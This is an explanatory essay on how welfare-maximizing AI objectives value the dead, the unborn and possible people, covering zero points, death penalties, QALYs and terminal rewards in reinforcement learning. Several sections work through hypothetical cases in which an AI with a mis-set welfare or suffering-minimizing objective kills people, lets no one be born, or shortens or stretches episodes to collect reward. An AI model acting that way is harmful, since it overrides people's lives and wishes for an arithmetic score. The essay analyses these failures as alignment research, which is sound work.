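# How welfare-maximizing AI objectives should value the dead, the unborn and those who no longer exist

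## What must a welfare objective say about people who do not exist?

A welfare-maximizing objective directs an artificial intelligence (AI) system to choose the available action that leads to the most human welfare. Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person, expressed as a number. Economists use objectives of this kind to judge health programmes and climate policy. Some researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to, use these objectives to model what a beneficial AI would aim at. But an AI with enough influence over medicine, food or family policy changes who is alive and who is born. It then has to compare outcomes with different people in them, so its objective must specify how to count a person who exists in one outcome but not in another. Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, deals with this problem.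 Derek Parfit's 1984 discussion is still the usual starting point.

### Scoring a fixed population

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one score. An AI using one estimates each person's welfare under each possible action and takes the action with the highest score, or the highest expected score if the outcome is uncertain. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use such functions to describe an ideal case in which an AI system serves society as a whole and not just its operator. Their two examples are the utilitarian function, which adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, and the Rawlsian function, which looks only at the worst-off person. Suppose one policy leaves three people at 5, 5 and 5, and another leaves them at 9, 6 and 1. The utilitarian function ranks the second policy higher, 16 to 15, while the Rawlsian function ranks the first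 higher, 5 to 1. Korinek and Balwit expect the idea to appeal to AI developers, who already train systems by maximizing utility, but they warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people imposing it mean well.

Individual utility functions and social welfare functions do not need to account for people who do not exist, so long as the same people are alive under every policy. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) gives the standard formal version, in which a society has N members, each member has a utility function over the possible states of the world, and the social welfare function maps the resulting list of N utilities to a single number. If the seventh member is dead in some state, the social welfare function still needs a number for that member. If a state contains an extra person, the list has N + 1 utilities, and a function defined for N does not apply.

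Many ordinary decisions change who will exist. In *Population axiology*, Greaves mentions having another child, dividing life-saving resources between the young and the old, limiting climate change and paying for condoms. Greaves also points out that a rule for fixed populations does not settle the rule for changing ones. The total view holds that the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare, and the average view that it is the one with the higher welfare per person. The two views always agree when the number of people is fixed, because the average is then the sum divided by the same number. They can disagree when the number varies. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) compares a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Both contain 1,000 units of welfare, so the total view ranks them equally, while the average view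 ranks the smaller world higher.

The gap is large in real data too. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, studied 101 countries between 1960 and 2019. Consumption per person grew an average of 2.1% a year. Total welfare, measured in the same consumption units, grew 6.2% a year, and population growth accounted for two thirds of that. Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of countries on the per-person measure to the 88th on the total measure, while Germany falls to the 11th.

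The choice between maximizing total and average welfare would affect what an AI does, as well as how it ranks populations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a very powerful AI that maximizes human welfare. Maximizing the total leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Maximizing the average gives the AI a reason to keep the population small, by means that could range from birth control to killing. Compromises between the two exist, but *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) presents a proof that no objective can meet all of a short list of attractive requirements.

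### Who is missing

"People who do not exist" covers quite different cases. The dead have had lives, and nothing an AI does now can change the welfare they had. But an AI can affect when living people die, which matters to those people in a straightforward way. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, see no puzzle in saying that someone gains by surviving a dangerous illness, since the illness affects how long the person lives, not whether they ever live.

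Other people are not alive yet but will be, whatever the AI does. One example is a child due next month when the AI is choosing between two school timetables. Greaves describes people who exist under every option as existing "necessarily". The choice may affect the child's welfare but not whether the child exists, so the child has a welfare number under every option, just as an adult does.

Possible people are those whose existence depends on the choice being made. If the AI decides whether a clinic offers fertility treatment, the child who might result exists in only one of the two outcomes. Blackorby and colleagues think the idea of what is good *for* the child does not apply here, because someone who never exists has no interests and cannot gain by coming into existence. They still think society can rank the two outcomes, but they doubt that the ranking can rest on a benefit to the child.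 The phrase "future generations" usually covers both children who will exist anyway and those who only might, and a child can move from one group to the other when the available options change.

### The zero level and the empty entry

A welfare scale needs a zero level, the welfare at which a life, or a stretch of it, is neither good nor bad for the person. Blackorby and colleagues define a neutral life as one as good as a life without any experiences, and they follow the usual convention of assigning it zero.

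The choice of zero, the point at which life becomes worth living, can change which population the total view favours, but it makes no difference on the average view. Take again the worlds of 100 people at 10 and 200 people at 5, which have equal totals. If the designers had set zero ten points too high, the true figures would be 20 and 15. The average view would still favour the smaller world, but the totals would be 2,000 and 3,000, so the total view would now favour the larger one. A mistake about zero could therefore change how many people an AI that maximizes total welfare tries to bring into the world.

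The zero level is a fact about lives, so the designer of a welfare objective must decide separately what value to enter for someone who is not alive, this year or ever. Under the zero rule, people who are dead or unborn contribute zero to the score. Economists often adopt this rule in one line of a model's set-up. Adhami and colleagues multiply the number of people alive in a year by each person's utility for that year and normalize "the value of death" to zero, so a year of life raises the score only if its utility is positive. *Verification Results for Age-Structured Models of Economic-Epidemics Dynamics* (2020), a mathematical treatment of epidemics and the economy, sets the utility of the dead and the "non-born" at zero. It therefore has to assume that the living have positive utility, because otherwise its imagined planner would have no aversion to deaths.

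Adhami and colleagues also value births and longer lives at the same rate. They use official American figures on reducing the risk of death to value a year of life in 2006 at about $185,000, or 4.87 times yearly consumption per person, so an American would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a life 1% shorter. They then assume that the same 5% would compensate for a 1% chance of never having been born. This is a reasonable shortcut for measuring growth, and they explain why they take it. But it gives the same value to a loss to a living person and a non-birth, while Blackorby and colleagues see a difference in kind between the two.

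A negative floor gives each dead person a fixed negative number in every period, and some versions do the same for the unborn. A designer might want this as a standing penalty on death. Exclusion leaves the dead and the unborn out of the calculation, including the head count used for an average. Broome's notation in *The value of living longer* suits exclusion well because it uses a special symbol, not a number, for any time when a person is not alive. The definition of a social welfare function must still specify how to treat that symbol, and skipping it is one option.

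Leaving out a person who does not exist gives the same total welfare as counting them at zero, but the averages differ, because a person counted at zero stays in the head count and pulls the average towards zero. A programmer who never considers this choice still adopts a rule, because code that averages welfare over the people currently alive applies exclusion, and code that adds up their welfare in effect applies the zero rule.

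### Moments or lives

A welfare objective can count welfare moment by moment or life by life. Snapshot accounting scores each moment by the welfare of the people alive then, and adds up the moments. Whole-life accounting scores an outcome by the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Broome pictures a chart with time running across the page and one line for each person. Snapshot accounting reads down the chart at one time, across everyone alive, while whole-life accounting reads along each person's line. Adhami and colleagues use snapshots, since their measure covers one year's welfare, much as gross domestic product covers one year's output. Philosophers mostly state the total and average views in whole-life form. Greaves counts everyone who ever lives, as do Chappell and colleagues.

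Whole-life and snapshot accounting record a death differently. In whole-life accounting, someone who dies at 40 remains in the count permanently, with a welfare total covering forty years. A longer life would have changed that total, but only people who never live have no total at all. In snapshot accounting, the same person has no welfare value at any moment after their death, so the objective needs a rule for the dead as well as for the unborn.

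Broome thinks snapshots get the value of long lives wrong. In his example, two countries each have exactly two people alive at any moment, all at the same constant welfare, but people in one country live twice as long. Every moment is the same in both, so snapshot accounting ranks the countries equal, although most of us would think the longer lives better. Broome considers adding each person's life expectancy to their welfare at each moment, but argues that this fails for another pair of countries, where two people are again alive at any time. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, one of the two people alive always has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The average life lasts two years in the first country and only a year and a half in the second, but the lifespans of the people alive add up to four years in both, so the scores tie again. The method gives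 longer lives too much weight because it counts them in more snapshots.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that only the amount of welfare matters, not how it is divided into lives. Broome concedes that this position has some philosophical basis but finds it implausible. Blackorby and colleagues also insist on lifetime welfare, but for the more practical reason that scoring welfare by period leads to counterintuitive advice about ending lives. The two methods agree in one case, when the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare in each of its years and years without life count as zero. The total is then the same whether one adds across years or across people first.

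### Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee

A small example lets us compare the rules on the same numbers. Ana, Ben and Cal are alive. Each has lived for 30 years at a constant level of welfare and has 10 years left. Cal's level is below zero, so each year is bad for Cal overall. Dee is a possible child who would live for 10 years.

| Person | Welfare per year | Years lived | Years to come | Lifetime welfare over all these years |
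|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +8 | 30 | 10 | +320 |
| Ben | +4 | 30 | 10 | +160 |
| Cal | −2 | 30 | 10 | −80 |
| Dee, if born | +3 | 0 | 10 | +30 |

The AI's horizon is the next 100 years. Its choices can affect how long Ana, Ben and Cal live and whether Dee is born. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody's welfare depends on anybody else's, and every year counts equally. If the three adults live only their ten years, they are dead for the other 90, and snapshot accounting needs a rule for those years. In a year after Ben's death, Ben's entry is 0 under the zero rule, a fixed negative number under a negative floor, and absent under exclusion. Dee counts as a possible person only because the AI's choice determines whether Dee is born. If the parents were going to have the child regardless, Dee would be a future person who exists anyway, with the same ten years at +3.

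All these figures assume that welfare can be measured and compared between people. Putting Ana at +8 and Ben at +4 implies that a year of Ana's life contains twice as much good as a year of Ben's, which no existing instrument could show. Chappell and colleagues call such units a simplification for illustration. Some economists distrust comparisons between people altogether and have tried to avoid them. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, reviews the best-known attempt, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion of 1939, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The US Environmental Protection Agency appealed to this criterion in 2023 when it valued deaths from climate change by what people in each country would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which made one Swiss life count for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi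 lives.

Broome argues that judging a change that helps some people and hurts others requires comparing their welfare, so it is better to make the comparison openly. As a common unit, Broome suggests a year of life in good health, which health economists already use in some form. Broome admits that this unit is only approximate, because some healthy years go much better than others. If Ana and Ben were both healthy, it would give their years the same value, so a designer who wanted to distinguish +8 from +4 would need an additional measure.

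## What happens if the dead count as zero?

Under the zero rule, a year in which someone is dead adds nothing to the score. Leaving Dee aside for now, suppose the AI adds up welfare over the next 100 years. If all three adults live out their ten years, Ana contributes 80, Ben 40 and Cal −20, for a score of 100. Killing Ana now would lower the score by 80 and killing Ben would lower it by 40, so the AI has good reason to keep both alive. Killing Cal now would raise it to 120. Whole-life accounting gives the same gain of 20, because Cal's lifetime total would stop at −60 instead of falling to −80.

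Not everyone will object to that. Cal's remaining years are bad for Cal by stipulation, and people who support assisted dying already accept that an earlier death can be better for someone. But the AI does not need Cal's consent, and it will choose killing Cal over helping him whenever killing gives a higher total. Suppose a treatment would raise Cal's welfare from −2 to −0.5 a year without reducing Ana's or Ben's. Cal would then contribute −5 over the decade, but he would contribute 0 if he were dead, so the AI would still choose to kill him. A better treatment that raised Cal to +1 a year would contribute +10, and the AI would prefer it to killing only if it reduced Ana and Ben's combined welfare by less than 10 units.

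### Moving the zero

Now add the same constant to every living person's yearly welfare and leave the dead at zero.

| Constant added | Ana | Ben | Cal | Score if all three live | Best available score | Whom the AI keeps alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | +4 | −2 | 100 | 120 | Ana and Ben |
| +3 | +11 | +7 | +1 | 190 | 190 | All three |
| −5 | +3 | −1 | −7 | −50 | 30 | Ana |

Adding 3 removes the AI's reason to kill Cal. Subtracting 5 gives it a reason to kill Ben as well as Cal, and to prevent Dee's birth, since Dee's years fall from +3 to −2. But the differences between people are the same in every row, with Ana always 4 above Ben and Ben always 6 above Cal.

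In a fixed population such a shift is harmless. If three people will live ten years each whatever the AI does, every option contains 30 years of life, and adding 3 to each year adds 90 to every option. The ranking stays put. But when the AI can kill Cal, one option contains 30 years of life and the other only 20, so the same constant adds 90 to the first and 60 to the second. With a constant k, the gain from killing Cal is 20 − 10k, which reaches zero at k = 2. (Multiplying all the numbers by a positive factor is still harmless, because it leaves zero where it was.)

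A developer could introduce a shift like this without noticing, and so take a view on whose life is worth living without meaning to. If welfare comes from a survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, nobody can score below zero, so the AI never gains by killing anyone, however miserable. But if the developer subtracts the average from each score, a routine step in preparing data for machine learning, somebody always falls below zero unless everyone is equally well off. In the example, subtracting the average turns +8, +4 and −2 into roughly +4.7, +0.7 and −5.3.

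Careful measurement would help, but experts can disagree even about whether a life's value is positive or negative. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) reports ratings that an agricultural economist and an animal welfare specialist gave to the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. Both put caged hens near the bottom, at −8 and −7, but the economist gave chickens raised for meat +3 and the specialist gave them −8. Knutsson calls these ratings judgment calls. Humans, unlike chickens, can say how their lives are going, but Knutsson cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that human life is much worse than most people think and that biases make their own ratings unreliable. An AI that accepted Benatar's argument would in effect apply something like the bottom row of the table.

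### Counting only suffering

This effect is most extreme when an objective counts only suffering, because no living person can score above zero and the dead score exactly zero. In the example, Ana's yearly welfare of +8 might consist of 10 units of good and 2 of suffering, Ben's +4 of 7 and 3, and Cal's −2 of 3 and 5. Together they would suffer 10 units a year, or 100 over the decade. An AI that minimizes suffering can reduce that total to zero by killing all three, including Ana, whose life goes very well.

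R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) raised this objection against Karl Popper, who had suggested minimizing avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People now alive would otherwise certainly suffer a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would oblige the ruler to use it. The same reasoning applies to single murders, because a person's future toothaches and illnesses will usually outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing. Grief and social disorder count against such killings, but Smart thought a state could manage those with a system of licences.

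Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, and Smart conceded that a "benevolent world-exploder" might violate them. But this is a weak objection to using the weapon. Smart thought we oppose even well-meaning tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to be miserable.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply the argument to a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goal and follows the goal's literal wording. If the goal were to minimize human suffering, they write, the machine would apparently find a way to kill all humans painlessly. They give this only one sentence, in a survey of moral theories that each go wrong when enforced literally. But replacing the ruler with a machine strengthens Smart's case. Utilitarians often reply to such examples that killing is unlikely to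 be the best option in real life, and a real ruler could hardly kill everyone without causing terror and pain. That reply relies on the killer's limited abilities, so it weakens as those abilities grow.

Milder versions of the view count happiness too but give suffering extra weight. If suffering counts triple, Ana's year is worth 10 − 6 = +4, Ben's 7 − 9 = −2 and Cal's 3 − 15 = −12, so the AI would kill Ben and Cal. With a weight above five, it would kill Ana too. Raising the weight works much like subtracting a constant, except that it subtracts more from people who suffer more.

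Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, faces the same kind of objection, because it would also recommend killing everyone painlessly if the future held more suffering than happiness. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are mostly miserable, would have to worry about this. Knutsson replies that a much weaker assumption is enough, because the total for the future could be negative even if the people alive now were happy. In a variant of the example, the AI can only kill everyone or no one. With one Cal, it would spare all three people, but with seven Cals the total for the decade would be 120 − 140 = −20, and it would kill all nine, including Ana and Ben.

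A defender of ordinary utilitarianism might say that it recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson finds this too vague without some way of counting situations, which is a fair objection when comparing moral theories. But for someone choosing an AI's objective, the actual world matters more than the number of possible ones. In the actual world, some future suffering is certain, while whether total welfare will be negative is open to dispute.

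### The constant that economists add

Economists can run into the same problem through a formula they use all the time. It gives the utility of consumption c as

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ),

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Most of the empirical estimates that *The Economics of p(doom)* draws on put θ above 1, and then the formula is negative at every level of consumption. With θ = 2 it becomes −1/c. Consumption of 1 gives a utility of −1, consumption of 10 gives −0.1, and consumption of 100 gives −0.01. Getting richer always helps, but nobody ever gets up to zero. A planner who uses this formula and assigns zero to the dead gains from every death, and gains most from the deaths of the poorest.

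This causes no trouble when economists compare different consumption paths for people who live equally long. Once survival is at stake, they need to add a constant b:

u(c) = b + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ).

Hall and Jones did this in their 2007 work on the value of life and health spending, and Jones did it again in a paper on AI and existential risk. With θ = 2, the formula becomes b − 1/c, so b determines both the consumption at which life is neutral, 1/b, and the maximum utility, since no amount of consumption can raise utility above b.

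One way to choose b is to look at what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Adhami and colleagues use an American figure that values a year of life at 4.87 times a year's average consumption. If consumption is measured in units of that average and θ is 2, a small gain in consumption at the average adds one unit of utility per unit consumed. An average year must then have a utility of 4.87, which makes b equal to 5.87. Life becomes neutral when consumption is 1/5.87, or 17%, of the American average. In 2006 that neutral point was about $6,500 a year. If θ is 1.5, the neutral point is about 8% of the average, and if θ is 1 (where utility becomes b plus the logarithm of c), it is below 1%.

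Adhami and colleagues do not use their figure to judge whose life is worth living, and nobody should, because what well-off Americans pay for safety is weak evidence about life on $6,000 a year. But if an AI fitted this formula to American data and applied it to the whole world with θ at 2, it would count the deaths of a great many poor people as improvements.

Growiec and Prettner avoid that result in *The Economics of p(doom)* by choosing a different zero point for utility. Their utility function is (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ). When θ is above 1, the "−1" amounts to adding a constant of 1/(θ−1), which makes utility zero at C = 1. They scale consumption so that 1 is the least a person needs to stay alive, and assume that consumption never falls below that level. They call non-negative utility "essential" to the exercise because they assume that utility drops to zero at death. Their planner can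 therefore never gain from a death. But their model cannot represent Cal, because in it anyone who consumes more than the bare minimum has a life worth living, whatever else is going on in it.

The position of zero also affects how much extinction risk a planner will accept for growth. Suppose an AI could permanently raise consumption from 100 to 1,000 times subsistence, but might kill everyone at the outset. With θ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives utilities of 0.99 and 0.999, so the planner should accept a risk of at most about 0.9%. If life became neutral at 50 times subsistence instead, the utilities would be 0.01 and 0.019, and the planner should accept up to 47%. Without a constant in the formula, the utilities are −0.01 and −0.001, and the planner should prefer certain extinction to either level of consumption.

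Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might even refuse to develop such an AI if some risk remained. If utility can grow without limit, a case they take from Jones, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, but the planner would still give up a remarkable amount to reduce it. These results also depend partly on setting zero utility at subsistence. That is sensible for a study of extinction, but it is a substantive assumption about poor people's lives, not just a choice of units.

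### When an agent's own episode ends

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward at each step. Many training tasks run in episodes that finish in a terminal state, after which reward counts as zero. The agent adds up its rewards over time, and its actions affect how long the episode lasts. This sum has the same form as a welfare total that counts the dead as zero, so results from this field are useful here. They are not evidence about how an AI would treat people, because the agent's own episode ends rather than a person's life.

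*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works this out for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer can fully run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. The paper treats the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. If the probabilities add up to 0.9 after some action, that action carries a 10% chance of death.

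Their Theorem 5 shows that dying in this sense has the same value for the agent as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. The proof assigns the missing probability to a "death" observation that repeats forever and carries no reward. Each term this adds to the expected sum is a probability multiplied by zero, so the value of every policy stays the same. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though no programmer set that value.

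Theorems 7 and 8 concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent will take it (Theorem 8). Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Ordinarily, this shift would not change what a reinforcement learner of this kind does.

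Both theorems are about certain death, but shifting the rewards can change an agent's choice well before they turn negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards lose half their weight at each step. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.25 and 1.25, but the safe policy is then worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42, so the agent takes the risk. If the zero were set a little too high, an AI in charge of people could make the same switch and accept more deaths in exchange for making the survivors better off, even if it wouldn't kill anyone outright.

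AIXI has to learn about its environment, including its own risk of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path it actually follows, AIXI's estimate of this risk shrinks towards zero even if the true risk stays high, because it only sees histories in which it has survived. An AI that looks after people would not have this problem, since it could estimate the death rate by observing people's deaths.

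Martin and colleagues also suggested that negative rewards might make AI safer, because an agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could threaten anyone. They admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers. If the AI's objective were human welfare, with lives given negative values and the dead counted as zero, it would have a reason to end human lives instead.

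Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating missing probability as a chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. In their main version, the agent judges each policy by the worst way the unknown part could turn out. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is zero forever, and the results match the death interpretation. If rewards are negative, the worst case is the lowest reward forever, so the agent no longer gains by choosing policies with more missing probability. Adding a constant to every reward then changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the reversal in Theorems 7 and 8 disappears.

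This avoids the problem for AIXI, although Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify so much pessimism. It does not help with people, because if Cal is dead next year, there is no welfare for the designer to be ignorant of. The death reading is also still in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies it to a definition of value under which a future that ends in the agent's death contributes nothing, not even the rewards the agent would collect before dying.

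### The same bias in working code

Programmers encountered this problem when training agents to imitate experts. In a popular method, a second network, called the discriminator, estimates how likely each move is to have come from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for moves that look more expert-like. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that the end of an episode implicitly counts as zero, while one common reward formula is never negative and another is never positive. Agents trained with the first therefore tend to prolong episodes, and those trained with the second tend to cut them short.

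They illustrate this with an expert that moves from a start state to a middle state to a goal. With a well-trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.3 and the last about 0.477. Moving back from the middle to the start earns about 0, because the expert never does it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so the expert's route is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing earns more, about 1.06. The direct route would earn more only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the last one earns.

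Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the reward after an episode ends is zero. They treat the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever, mark it with an extra input, and let the discriminator learn its reward from whether the expert reaches it. In the three-state example, a reward of about 0.15 per step after the goal would be enough to make the direct route better, because the dawdling agent starts collecting it two steps later. Here the right number comes from the expert's behaviour, but a welfare objective cannot get the value of being dead this way, because no expert can demonstrate it.

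Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the problem into two tests. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to keep going in the first and stop early in the second. They ran three public implementations of an imitation algorithm, 15 times each. Two matched the expert when continuing was best and did worse than random when stopping was best. The third did the reverse. The algorithm was supposedly the same in all three, so the difference came from details of the code.

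Another algorithm in the tests learned from preferences between short stretches of behaviour. Its performance varied between expert and random from run to run. It compared stretches of equal length and ignored whether they would end the episode. Every such stretch had the same total reward, so the algorithm learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random starting values. An AI could have a similar problem learning about welfare. Comparisons between equally long lives might show that Ana's years go better than Ben's, and even by how much, but they could not show which level of welfare counts as zero, because adding the same constant to every year would leave the comparisons unchanged. To find zero, the AI would need judgments about whether a longer or a shorter life is better.

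Learning a value for the end of an episode has limits too. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested an adapted version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method in small grid worlds where an episode can end in success or failure. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Agents with a learned terminal reward settled on inferior policies in these worlds, which Jena and colleagues attributed to the method not distinguishing between endings. A welfare objective with a single value for being dead has a similar weakness, because it treats a death from illness the same as a killing at the same age.

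Jena and colleagues recommend a reward that can be positive or negative, and report better results with it across three runs per task. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that such a reward often teaches the agent to quit, because early in training the discriminator can easily identify a beginner and most rewards are negative. Jena and colleagues' mathematical argument compares complete routes under a perfect discriminator, so it does not address this early stage.

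The zero is still standard several years after these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for estimating the value of a move, in which a switch sets all future value to zero if the next state is terminal. Leaving out the switch is a common bug that makes the agent count rewards it will never receive. *ReBound* (2026), on training fast driving, explains that when a collision ends the episode, the car's value estimates include rewards only up to the first crash. A crash therefore lowers the total if the remaining rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

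Designers now often handle this by choosing the constant themselves. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move, gives the agent a fixed positive reward at every step, as in the +3 row of the table, partly to discourage it from ending the episode early and partly to keep its total reward positive. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by predicting where they will end up. The usual method overestimates their prospects because it ignores how much of the future a failure removes, and the paper adds two corrections to account for that loss. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn an environment once and then work out the best behaviour for any choice of terminal rewards, so a designer can at least see what each choice would lead to.

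There is no agreed reward for the step that ends an episode. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), one simulated robot receives its usual bonus of 1 on that step, another receives 0, and a third receives a penalty of 1.

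## What happens if death carries a negative value?

A designer who wants to stop the AI from killing Cal could make death lower the score, either for every year a person is dead or once, when the person dies.

### A charge for every dead year

Suppose each year in which Ana, Ben or Cal is dead counts as −5 instead of 0. If Cal lives out his ten years at −2, he contributes −20 for those years and −450 for the other 90, a total of −470. If the AI kills him now, he contributes −500. Keeping him alive is therefore better by 30 points, whereas under the zero rule killing him was better by 20.

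The AI would also keep Cal alive at −4.9, because that is a tenth of a point a year better than being dead at −5. It would do so even if he were in constant pain and begged to be allowed to die, because the sum doesn't include what he wants. If medicine could extend his ten years to fifty, the AI would extend them, since forty more years at −4.9 would total 4 points more than forty years dead.

For people who are already alive, a floor of −5 ranks the options exactly as if the designer had added 5 to every living year and left the dead at zero. The AI therefore treats any life between −5 and 0 as worth prolonging. The floor also gives the AI more reason to lengthen lives rather than improve them. Suppose it can either raise each of Ana's ten years from +8 to +10, which adds 20 points, or give her two more years at +8. Those two years add 16 points if the dead count as zero, so the AI improves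 her life, but they add 26 with the floor, so it lengthens her life instead.

The effect on births depends on whether the AI also applies the negative value to people who have never lived. Here are the results for Dee, who would live for ten years at +3.

| Charge | Score if Dee is never born | Score if Dee is born | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 a year, only for people who have lived | 0 | 30 − 450 = −420 | Prevents the birth |
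| −5 a year, for the unborn as well | −500 | 30 − 450 = −420 | Brings about the birth |
| D, once, at death | 0 | 30 − D | Allows the birth only if D is below 30 |

In the first row, at +3 a year, the birth would raise the score only if Dee lived for more than 62.5 of the next 100 years. If the AI looked 1,000 years ahead, Dee would have to live for more than 625. A far-sighted AI with this objective would therefore prevent practically every birth, however good the child's life would be.

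Assigning the negative value to the unborn as well reverses this. Dee's birth now adds 80 points, and any life valued above −5 a year would also add points. Even a child who lived ten bad years, each valued at −4.9, would add one point.

### One charge at death

Subtracting D only once, when Cal dies, may not protect him at all, though it looks more moderate and is closer to how people usually think of death, as an event that happens once. He will die within the 100 years whatever the AI does, so the score loses D in both cases, and killing him now still gains 20 points.

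The negative value on death does protect Cal if his natural death falls outside the period that the AI considers. With a five-year horizon, killing him would add 10 points and subtract D, so the AI would spare him if D were above 10. It would also have a reason to delay other deaths until just after the five years end.

Discounting later years has a similar effect. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a single charge of D is worth the same as a charge of 3% of D in every year from then on, for ever. A one-off charge of 100 then works exactly like a floor of −3 a year. At this rate D must exceed about 67 to save Cal, but Dee will be born only if D is below about 36, so no single charge does both. (The clash comes from Dee's short life. If Dee would live for 80 years, the limit would be about 1,040.)

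None of this depends much on the particular numbers, because over any period

deaths = people alive at the start + births − people alive at the end.

The AI cannot change the first term. Over a long enough period, the last term falls to zero for everyone now alive or born early on, so each birth eventually adds one death. An AI told only to minimize deaths would therefore keep existing people alive as long as it could and allow no births. If it also counted welfare, it would allow a birth only if it expected the child's lifetime welfare to exceed D. With D at 350, it would prevent the birth of another Ana, whose forty years at +8 total 320.

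### Where health economists put death

Health economists also place death on a numerical scale, and their figures give some idea of where a floor might go. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, with perfect health at 1 and dead at 0. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Setting dead at 0 follows the zero rule, but the health weight for a living person can be negative, in conditions researchers call "states worse than dead".

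The weights often come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert its answers into weights with a "value set", usually based on interviews in which members of the public imagine being in poor health. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, explains how such an interview can produce a negative weight. Someone might be indifferent between living 5 years in perfect health and living 10 years in perfect health followed by 10 years in a bad state. If the bad state has weight j, then 5 = 10 + 10j, so j is −0.5. A person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad state gives it a weight of −1, the lowest this version of the question can record. Researchers usually cap negative answers at −1 anyway because extreme ones would dominate the averages, though Schneider calls the cap rather arbitrary.

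Some critics doubt that people can answer such questions. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* describes the objection that, if being dead means not existing, interviewees are comparing a health state with no state. That is a fair worry about what their answers mean, but an AI that can extend lives has to make the comparison somehow.

The lowest weight given to any health state varies between studies. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), based on interviews with 1,200 adults, puts the worst state at −0.567. The older British set, which uses data from the early 1990s, puts it at −0.594, but an earlier set for England, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, puts it at only −0.285. If death is valued at −0.3, an AI using the English set would never gain by killing anyone, but one using either British set would gain by killing people in the worst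 states.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, did not recommend the English set because of concerns about its data and modelling. It will adopt the 2026 set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that when researchers reworked 39 past decisions with the new weights, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer drugs that improve patients' lives without lengthening them. The new set tends to put patients further above dead, which makes extra years worth more, and it evidently puts many health states closer together, which makes improvements worth less. As a result, it often gives longer lives more weight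 relative to better ones, although no one decided that it should.

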